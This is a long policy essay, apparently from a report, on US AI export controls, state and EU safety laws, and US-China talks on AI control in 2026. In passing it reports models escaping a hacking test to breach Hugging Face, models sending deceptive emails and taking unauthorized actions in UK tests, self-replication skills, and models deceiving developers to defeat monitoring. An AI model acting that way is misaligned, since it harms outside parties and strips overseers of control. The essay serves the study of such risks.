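The OpenAI case also suggests that the administration was not only punishing Anthropic, though there were grounds for suspecting it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. But officials also restricted OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with them, after they decided that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities. They were probably worried about the capabilities, though the bad relationship may still explain why the dispute with Anthropic escalated so quickly.

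### The rulebook that nobody published

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, then decided not to publish it. The framework was not classified, but an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it. Staff from leading AI companies reviewed the framework at the White House on August 4, and companies that were not invited had to rely on leaks.

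According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Various officials would review the models, with no single agency in charge. Companies heard that they should submit models that were nearly ready for release. The framework leaves out open-weight models. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that these include the models Washington worries about most, Chinese ones that have nearly caught up with America's best.

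Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". On September 10 the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

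### A license without a test

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued in June that the United States now had a licensing system for AI. On this view, officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and chose export controls because they knew Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. This view has some support. On the day of the order, an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defenses. The GPT-5.6 restrictions also support it, since they covered Americans from the start.

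The administration responds that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. The June 2 order and the August framework do leave that decision to companies, but on June 12 one company lost its product three days after choosing to release it. Other companies have strong reason to consider that risk when planning their next release.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
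|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Order with penalties | Request | Voluntary |
| Models covered | One company's | One company's | Closed models above an undefined level |
| Published criteria | None | None | None |
| Who reviews | Commerce Department, with tests by CAISI | White House offices, with tests by CAISI | Various officials |
| Stated danger | Cyberattack, foreign military intelligence | Cyberattack by foreign states | National security risk, undefined |

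Transformer also called this "the worst version" of a licensing system, and the table supports that description. Under a safety standard, Anthropic would have known in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, and its competitors would have faced the same standard. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

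The two criticisms are consistent, because Washington gained a licensing agency's power to grant or refuse permission but had no public test for deciding when to use it. Anthropic accepts such a power if a law sets fair and open rules for using it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) opposes the power itself and fears that officials would use it to punish companies they dislike. Publishing the criteria would address much of Anthropic's objection, but not Cato's.

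The episode had some benefits. Anthropic strengthened a safeguard, companies began work on a common way to rate jailbreaks, and government scientists at CAISI tested two major models, even though the June 2 order had given CAISI's parent institute such a small role. But companies that cannot read the deal learn little from it about what will satisfy the government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) concluded that such a changeable approach was "not a win for security".

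### The danger that nobody was checking for

Officials aimed these measures at misuse, not loss of control. The NSA's benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, and a model can hack well whether or not it follows its developers' instructions.

Two models that Washington restricted and then released took unauthorized actions during tests that summer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the versions that OpenAI released on July 9, was one of two models that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its July tests, such as sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the results do not show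 how the public versions behave. Its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test to real targets.

Export controls would have been little help in any of these cases. The Hugging Face breach began with OpenAI's own test and involved no foreign customer. An order like Lutnick's would have left OpenAI's American employees free to run the same test. The power to withdraw a model within hours could still be useful if a model already in public use began to act against its users. But the government would then want to stop everyone from running it, including the company that built it.

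Under the August framework, a company would reportedly have to keep a model in a secure environment while the government reviews it, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. These requirements might reduce the chance of an accident inside the company, but their purpose may just be to prevent theft, and the review lasts no more than 30 days.

At the end of September, the White House got Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to sign a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This agreement did address the models' own conduct. The companies agreed to independent audits and to controls that monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but nobody announced any way to enforce them, whereas Lutnick had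 threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties over foreign users.

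## Does security framing favor export controls over safety standards?

The US government enforced its limits on foreign users of AI models with penalties but relied on promises about how the models would behave. This is much what one would expect from Wæver's account of the security label. Five features of export controls plausibly explain the pattern. They use powers that officials already have, take effect quickly, require no published reasons, target a named foreign adversary, and appear to put their costs on foreigners. A safety standard usually needs a new law, public criteria, and officials to monitor domestic companies for years.

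### Powers that officials already have

The 2018 export law lets the Commerce Department skip public comment and shields its decisions from the usual court challenges to agency actions. No federal law gives any agency similar authority over how companies build or test AI models. Biden's reporting requirement was a partial exception, but it only made companies answer questions. An official who wants to act quickly will therefore probably use export law, whatever the danger is.

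Calling something a national security threat lets US officials use national security statutes, which cover exports, foreign investment, secrets and wartime production but contain little about whether a commercial product is reliable. The European Union leaves national security to its member states, but its AI Act of 2024 regulates the most capable models as products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the dangers covered by the rules it began enforcing on August 2. Washington's preference for export controls may therefore come more from the laws Congress has already passed than from the security framing.

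### Speed

Export controls can take effect within weeks, as the 2022 chip rules did, or within hours, as the order on Fable 5 did. Safety standards take much longer. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and he signed a milder bill, SB 53, that September. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later.

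Officials can also quickly reverse measures that were quick to adopt, as they did with the Fable order and the AI Diffusion Rule. Laws are harder to change, but the EU has postponed its rules for many "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments that postponed those rules also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, and the rules for the most advanced models took effect on time.

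To address loss of control, somebody must be able to withdraw a misbehaving model within hours, and companies must keep testing new models through several changes of government. Export law gives the US government a clumsy way to withdraw a model, but nothing like a lasting testing requirement.

### Reasons that officials can keep secret

The government never published its criteria for the Fable order. The security company Recorded Future notes that neither of the likely motives, punishing Anthropic or keeping valuable technology from China, would help a company predict the next order.

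Security framing probably makes secrecy easier to justify, because officials can argue, sometimes correctly, that explaining a hacking technique would help attackers. A regulator could not give that reason for keeping a car safety rule secret.

Safety laws leave room for secrecy too. Under SB 53, companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, and the public has no right to see incident reports. European companies send their safety plans privately to the AI Office. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents this as a weakness of the European rules, since California makes companies publish theirs. But the criteria are public in both places, so companies can find out in advance what the law requires.

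### A foreign adversary

Export controls suit a danger that comes from a foreign government, and the chip bills won support from both parties partly because the parties shared an adversary. But export law offers little help to an official who sees a misaligned model itself as the enemy.

Naming an adversary can also lead to looser controls. Trump's officials cited the same rivalry with China to justify letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip there.

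### Who pays

The claim that the burden of export controls falls abroad is the weakest of the five. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion in the spring of 2025, after the US government stopped it from selling H20 chips to China. Americans lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

American AI companies have also accepted some safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill SB 315, which the state House passed 110 to 0, according to Rewind 93.5. They gave up fairly little by supporting it, since large developers already published safety plans. They would have more reason to oppose a law that could keep their best model off the market.

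### What the state laws require

Three states have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom called California's law a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have followed it closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model among the states. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

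*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law's text, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. The plan must cover models that the company uses only internally, including the danger that one will get around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

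Companies must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Wiener's office calls the duty to report deception a world first.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs.

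New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have barred companies from deploying an AI model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended law, which she signed in March 2026, omits the ban.

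The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own plan, so a company with a lax plan could pass.

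This is the main weakness of all three laws. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. The reporting rules also have a billion-dollar threshold, close to the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues place the start of bounded loss of control, so companies don't have to report many smaller failures that would give early warning.

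When Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, California's law was the only one of the three in force, and it probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was apparently far less than a billion dollars. The clause on deception might have applied, but it is unclear whether a model that breaks out of a hacking test has deceived its developer, or whether the exception for tests would cover the breakout.

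### What the EU's code requires

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed any of it. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's maximum fine is $3 million for each repeat violation.

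The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four dangers, including loss of control. A company must set measurable risk levels, test its model against them, and add a safety margin in case the model improves or gets around its safeguards. It must also guard against the model deceiving its testers. Outside experts must normally test the model too, with access to a version that has the fewest safeguards.

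If the company decides the risk is unacceptable, it may not develop, sell or use the model until it has fixed the problem. It may also have to withdraw a model already on the market. No state law is that strict. The code also requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, which fits the Hugging Face case much better than California's rule does.

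| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Commission enforces the underlying law from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | Company describes its use of outside testers | Same as California | Annual audit of compliance | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
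| Must a company stop if it finds an unacceptable risk? | Only if its own plan requires it | Same as California | Same as California | Yes |

The company still decides what counts as acceptable, so the code's strength depends on the officials who check the company's reasoning. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a newer recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, and describes the unit for the riskiest models as small. Europe passed the law without first building an agency large enough to enforce it, which supports the claim that standards are hard because they need lasting oversight.

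### How the sponsors argued

Wiener's office argued for SB 53 mostly by citing transparency, public trust and the advice of Newsom's experts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Legislators listed loss of control in the law's findings, alongside hacking and biological attacks, as a possible result of "malicious uses and malfunctions". They mentioned national security mainly as a reason to withhold information.

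Representative Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois law, said governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards so that people could trust them, according to the Daily Herald. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, another sponsor, said the law would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The findings in New York's RAISE Act use similar language, referring to catastrophic risks, timely information and the need for developers to take due care. The European code invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for dangers that scientists cannot yet fully assess. This closely fits what Corry called riskification.

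An American state cannot run its own export policy, and in the EU national governments make most decisions on export licenses. These legislators could not have responded to loss of control with a chip ban, even if they had called it the gravest threat to the nation. Their choice of standards is therefore not good evidence that risk language produces standards and security language produces export controls. Their laws show that standards can pass without a security argument, but not that such an argument would have stopped them.

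Guo and Zhang argue that securitization brought AI to governments' attention, but that older institutional habits shaped what governments then did about it. Their account fits Europe, which regulates AI much as it regulates medical devices or machinery. It fits the United States less well, because Washington's strongest AI measures have been export controls rather than the sector-by-sector risk management they describe.

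Risk language did not guarantee success either. Wiener used much of the same language to argue for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Some supporters of SB 53 also appealed to international competition. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media said that Americans would need to trust AI's safety for the country to win the AI race.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and both dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. If security language leads governments to focus less on loss of control, the institutes' work should have shifted away from it after the name changes.

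Britain's AI Safety Institute named loss of control as a priority at the start, along with misuse, harm to society and the security of AI systems. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not change.

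The institute's work on loss of control grew. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. These include obtaining money and computing power, and stealing the model's own weights. By the institute's count, the best models' success rate on tests of self-replication rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. The fund started with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. That summer the institute reported the 19 unauthorized actions that models had taken during its tests.

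The new name can't explain all of this, because the institute had started some of the research earlier and loss of control became easier to study as models improved. But the work evidently continued after the renaming, and researchers were still willing to join. In July 2025 the experts behind the EU's safety chapter praised the institute for hiring people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although it had no regulation to enforce.

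The American institute had focused on misuse from the start. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and late that year it and the British institute tested models from both companies before release. They measured the models' skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Skill in AI development matters for loss of control because a model that can do AI research could help build its successor.

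On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would test commercial models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, examine foreign models for hidden flaws, and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. The rivalry with China gave it a new reason to test models, and that September it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

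Loss of control remained part of CAISI's work. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research program on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI's help. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, and listed models that pursue misaligned aims without any attacker as one danger. This work is modest compared with the British program, but CAISI also did little on the subject under its old name.

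There is stronger evidence that the security turn pushed out work on fairness and discrimination than that it pushed out work on loss of control. Britain dropped bias from the remit of its AI institute. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from outside partners.

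### Does security language block regulation altogether?

Some critics think export controls are a side issue, because talk of a race with China persuades governments to give up regulation itself. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and traces it to officials and companies on both sides of the Pacific. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Abiri's clearest example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, after supporters warned that America might otherwise lose to China.

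Abiri argues that sacrificing safeguards for speed makes sense only if a country that moves faster can keep its lead, regulation greatly slows innovation, and racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. He rejects all three claims. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. He thinks clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, as environmental standards pushed carmakers toward electric vehicles. He expects deregulation to expose countries to cyberattacks and disinformation soon, engineered pathogens later, and finally systems nobody can control.

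The argument about leads is less decisive than Abiri suggests, because someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is close may think a lead of even a few months could settle the contest. Abiri's other two arguments do not depend on how long a lead lasts, and the one about safety matters most for loss of control.

The claim is too strong, though, as an explanation of what governments have done. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against such laws, citing a race with adversaries, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. Illinois followed in July with a stricter law. Abiri also writes that the sacrifice of regulation survives because it serves companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story. If so, they might oppose regulation just as firmly without the security argument, perhaps by talking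 about jobs. Brookings similarly attributes the federal stalemate to worries about innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government, only some of which concern security.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that engineers cannot call a system safe until somebody has decided how much danger is tolerable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should add no more than about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed to it, and he thought society should set such limits, with technologists only supplying the numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups now use both the arms race and "existential" risk to set the limits themselves. They add that terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" are still used, but without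 the strict tests that once went with them.

They describe Cold War nuclear regulation somewhat too favorably. Until 1974 a single American agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it kept a good deal secret from the people living near its plants. But their main point applies to the new laws. California, New York and Illinois let each developer define its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European code requires a company to justify its choice, but does not set a maximum probability of disaster. So legislators who took loss of control seriously still let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

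### What security language opened

The reply to both criticisms is that security language persuaded people whom safety language had not. Vance began his Paris speech by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Sixteen months later, the same administration had set up voluntary reviews of new models before release, out of fear of hacking. Recorded Future expects the reviews to become compulsory in practice.

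This is decent evidence that the security argument can get government testers into a laboratory, but weaker evidence that they will test for the right thing. Testing a model's hacking skill helps a little with assessing loss of control, because a model needs that skill to break out of a closed environment, but it does not measure the model's tendencies. The European code requires companies to consider both capabilities and tendencies, including a model's resistance to changes in its goals, as sources of risk. Washington's published rules do not require tests of either.

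Britain supports the reply better, because its renamed institute studies how models themselves behave. But that institute started with staff and a remit that covered loss of control, and CAISI had less of both to build on.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Main framing | Speed | Legal basis | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Threat from China | Weeks | Export law of 2018 | Indirect; tracking chips could help to check a future limit on training |
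| Export order on Fable 5 | Foreign military use of a hacking tool | Hours | Same law, in a disputed use | Almost none, since the company could keep running the model |
| Federal model reviews | National security, mainly cyberattack | Weeks | Voluntary agreements and an executive order | Small; tests measure some relevant skills |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Security, with a research program on control | Months | No power to compel companies | Better tests and research, but no power to stop a model |
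| State safety laws | Risk to the public | About one to two years, including failed drafts | State law | Plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits |
| EU AI Act and code | Risk, with precaution | Over five years | EU law | Most direct; companies must stop if they find the risk unacceptable |

Security framing favors export controls over safety standards in Washington, though probably less than its critics think. The best evidence comes from Congress, where sponsors used the national security argument for both kinds of bill. By December 2026, three chip bills were close to passing, while the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill had been waiting for more than a year. Secrecy and the habit of looking for a foreign enemy contribute to the difference, but existing law seems to matter most, because it lets officials restrict exports the same day they see a security threat but doesn't let them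 order a safety test.

The bias therefore comes from American law as it stands in 2026, which Congress could change. If Congress gave an agency the power to test models for loss of control, officials worried about national security would have a second tool and might well use it. Until then, persuading officials that loss of control is a security threat will probably lead first to controls on foreigners, which do little about a model that escapes from an American laboratory.

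## Does security framing crowd out international cooperation on control?

If a model escaped from a laboratory in the United States or China, the other country would need the host government's help to contain it. Critics of the security framing say it makes such help less likely, because officials who see another country as the threat will not want to share technical information with it or accept limits alongside it.

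If critics are right that security framing crowds out cooperation, the diplomatic record should contain signs of it. Governments would refuse or cancel talks, or might limit them to misuse and weapons, where each can ask the other to behave better, and leave out the risk that their own laboratories lose control of AI. They might also withhold safety research from each other, or reject the inspections that a joint limit on AI would need, because inspectors could learn secrets. Limited cooperation is weak evidence that security framing is the cause, since governments also neglect many shared problems that they don't treat as security threats.

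The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and promised to work together, but they accepted no limits. China signed even though the United States had tightened its chip export controls two weeks earlier.

### Geneva and Lima

Later that month President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans came mainly from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. In separate statements afterward, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology and wanted the United Nations to be the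 main forum for governing AI. The two governments announced no agreement and held no second round while Biden was president.

In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. This is the clearest cancellation of the period, but it was unrelated to AI.

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It was worth having, but neither side gave up much to make it. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, and few leaders would want to give a machine that decision. The statement also did not address what an AI system might do outside nuclear command.

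### Three summits in 2026

In May 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and most of the work on it took place in trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI in New York on September 20, during a meeting on economic issues. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that count as national security threats.

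Xi came to Washington that week for a summit on September 24 and 25. Afterward the White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", and a communication channel for incidents. China published almost the same sentence but kept the term AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). AI is seventh in the official list published by Xinhua (*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

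Neither government mentioned loss of control or any plan to slow development in its AI item, and neither defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. Nearly two months later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

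Xi said at the summit that people must keep the development of AI "always under human control", while Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took Trump's post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to describing work on loss of control, because testers could look for models that resist shutdown or deceive their developers. But Bessent did not say the tests would cover such behavior, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to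 slow down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither Xinhua's English report nor its longer Chinese one mentions this agreement. In the English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese report adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

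Governments often leave things out of these accounts, so the omission does not mean that Xi refused, but Beijing has published no promise that anyone could hold it to. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It was still a small advance, because in February both governments had declined to sign a voluntary declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

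| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Commitment on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to US restrictions; wanted the UN to lead | None |
| Lima, Nov. 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Same | None beyond nuclear weapons |
| Washington, Sept. 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits; channel for incidents | Same | To talk, and to set up a channel for undefined incidents |
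| Shenzhen, Nov. 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | Xi urged coordination on safety and human control of AI | None |

Neither country promised in any of these meetings to test its own models for loss of control, report failures inside its laboratories, limit training or let the other country check its compliance. Xi's remarks came closest to addressing loss of control, but he was saying what both countries should do, and China had already used the phrase about human control in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

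### What an incident channel could do

Rivalry between states does not rule out an agreement on control. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They also promised to keep improving their safeguards against such incidents. Each was admitting to its main enemy that it might lose control of its own weapons.

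The Americans' September proposal to cover only incidents that threaten national security would probably work for a crisis. If an AI system copied itself from California to servers in Shanghai, both governments would regard that as a threat and want to talk. The proposal would work less well for early warnings. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they did little lasting damage and no country was in danger, so an official could reasonably decide that Beijing did not need to know. But Chinese engineers who run similar tests could have learned from the incident how such models get out.

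A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister refused to take a call from the American defense secretary. The AI channel could fail the same way if the first serious incident coincided with a dispute over Taiwan.

### Chips at the negotiating table

China has complained about chip controls throughout these talks. It argues that Washington cannot ask for cooperation while trying to hold back Chinese companies. November's *Qiushi* essay makes the same complaint.

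The timing of the meetings is some evidence that the controls have not driven China away from talks. On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centers. The summit went ahead, and Bessent returned with the understanding on military AI. The American side was also dealing with a scandal over Nvidia and a cabinet split over China policy, according to The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026).

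The controls may still hinder cooperation in a less visible way, because China might have offered more without them. Washington could also use them as a bargaining tool, for example by selling better chips in return for limits on how Chinese companies use them. Offering the H200 would not achieve much now. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own. Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be worth more to China, but the AI Overwatch Act would ban their sale there. If it passes, a security measure will have removed the concession most likely to interest Beijing. This would be crowding out in the strict sense, though no American official is known to have planned such a trade.

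If security framing puts defense and intelligence agencies in charge, it is also odd that Treasury Secretary Bessent runs the American side of the talks. National Security Council staff went to Geneva in 2024, but by 2026 Bessent was handling AI along with tariffs and coal. This gives AI a place in meetings that both leaders want to succeed. However, a promise about AI may now depend on how the rest of the bargaining goes, and the negotiators may know little about how models misbehave.

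Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and also that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. These positions are compatible as long as the agreement covers only military uses of AI, but an agreement on how fast laboratories may develop AI would force a choice between them.

### Secret tests

The United States and China have already narrowed their scientific cooperation. In December 2024 they renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement, but the State Department limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI. A month earlier, the United States had brought together an international network of government AI safety institutes without China.

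American export rules do not cover published research, so it still moves freely between the United States and China, and scientists from both countries sign joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered when cooperation on technical AI safety might help a rival build dangerous systems or reveal sensitive information. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. The danger therefore depends on the kind of research, and a ban on all cooperation would give up some useful and fairly safe work.

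Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described. Trump's June order told the National Security Agency to judge models' hacking skills with classified benchmarks, and the White House has kept its review framework from the American public. Officials can hardly share with China what they withhold from small American companies. They have good reason to keep some tests secret, because a test of whether a model can break into a power grid may teach people how to do it. Tests of whether a model lies to its developers are less sensitive, but if the same agencies handle both kinds, they may well classify both.

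Verification has the same difficulty on a larger scale. To check a limit on training, inspectors would need to know where the large clusters of chips are and roughly what they are doing. The American and Chinese governments increasingly regard those data centers as military assets, so neither has much reason to welcome foreign inspectors. A Chinese official who thinks Washington wants to cripple China's AI industry would probably suspect the inspectors of choosing targets for the next round of export controls.

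### China's other partners

China has meanwhile pursued AI diplomacy with other countries. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Each government supported the other's resolution. A year later they were less cooperative. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

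Li's offer mainly concerned access to AI, which matters more to most developing countries than misaligned superintelligence does. Offering access lets China win their support without limiting its own laboratories. Beijing's support for "global governance" is therefore weak evidence that it would accept outside checks, though its statements about control may still be sincere. Two rival sets of institutions could also leave the countries with the most capable models without a shared forum.

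### Slowing down together

A slowdown would be the hardest thing to agree on. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July asked only for international work on the tools a slowdown would need. These tools matter because a slowdown that nobody can check rewards whoever cheats. Building them would not commit any government to using them, so even an official determined to win the AI race could agree to it.

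Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September and said they were slowing down. When Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's slowdown, he also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. He apparently meant pressure from other American companies, so it is unclear what he would do if the pressure came from China.

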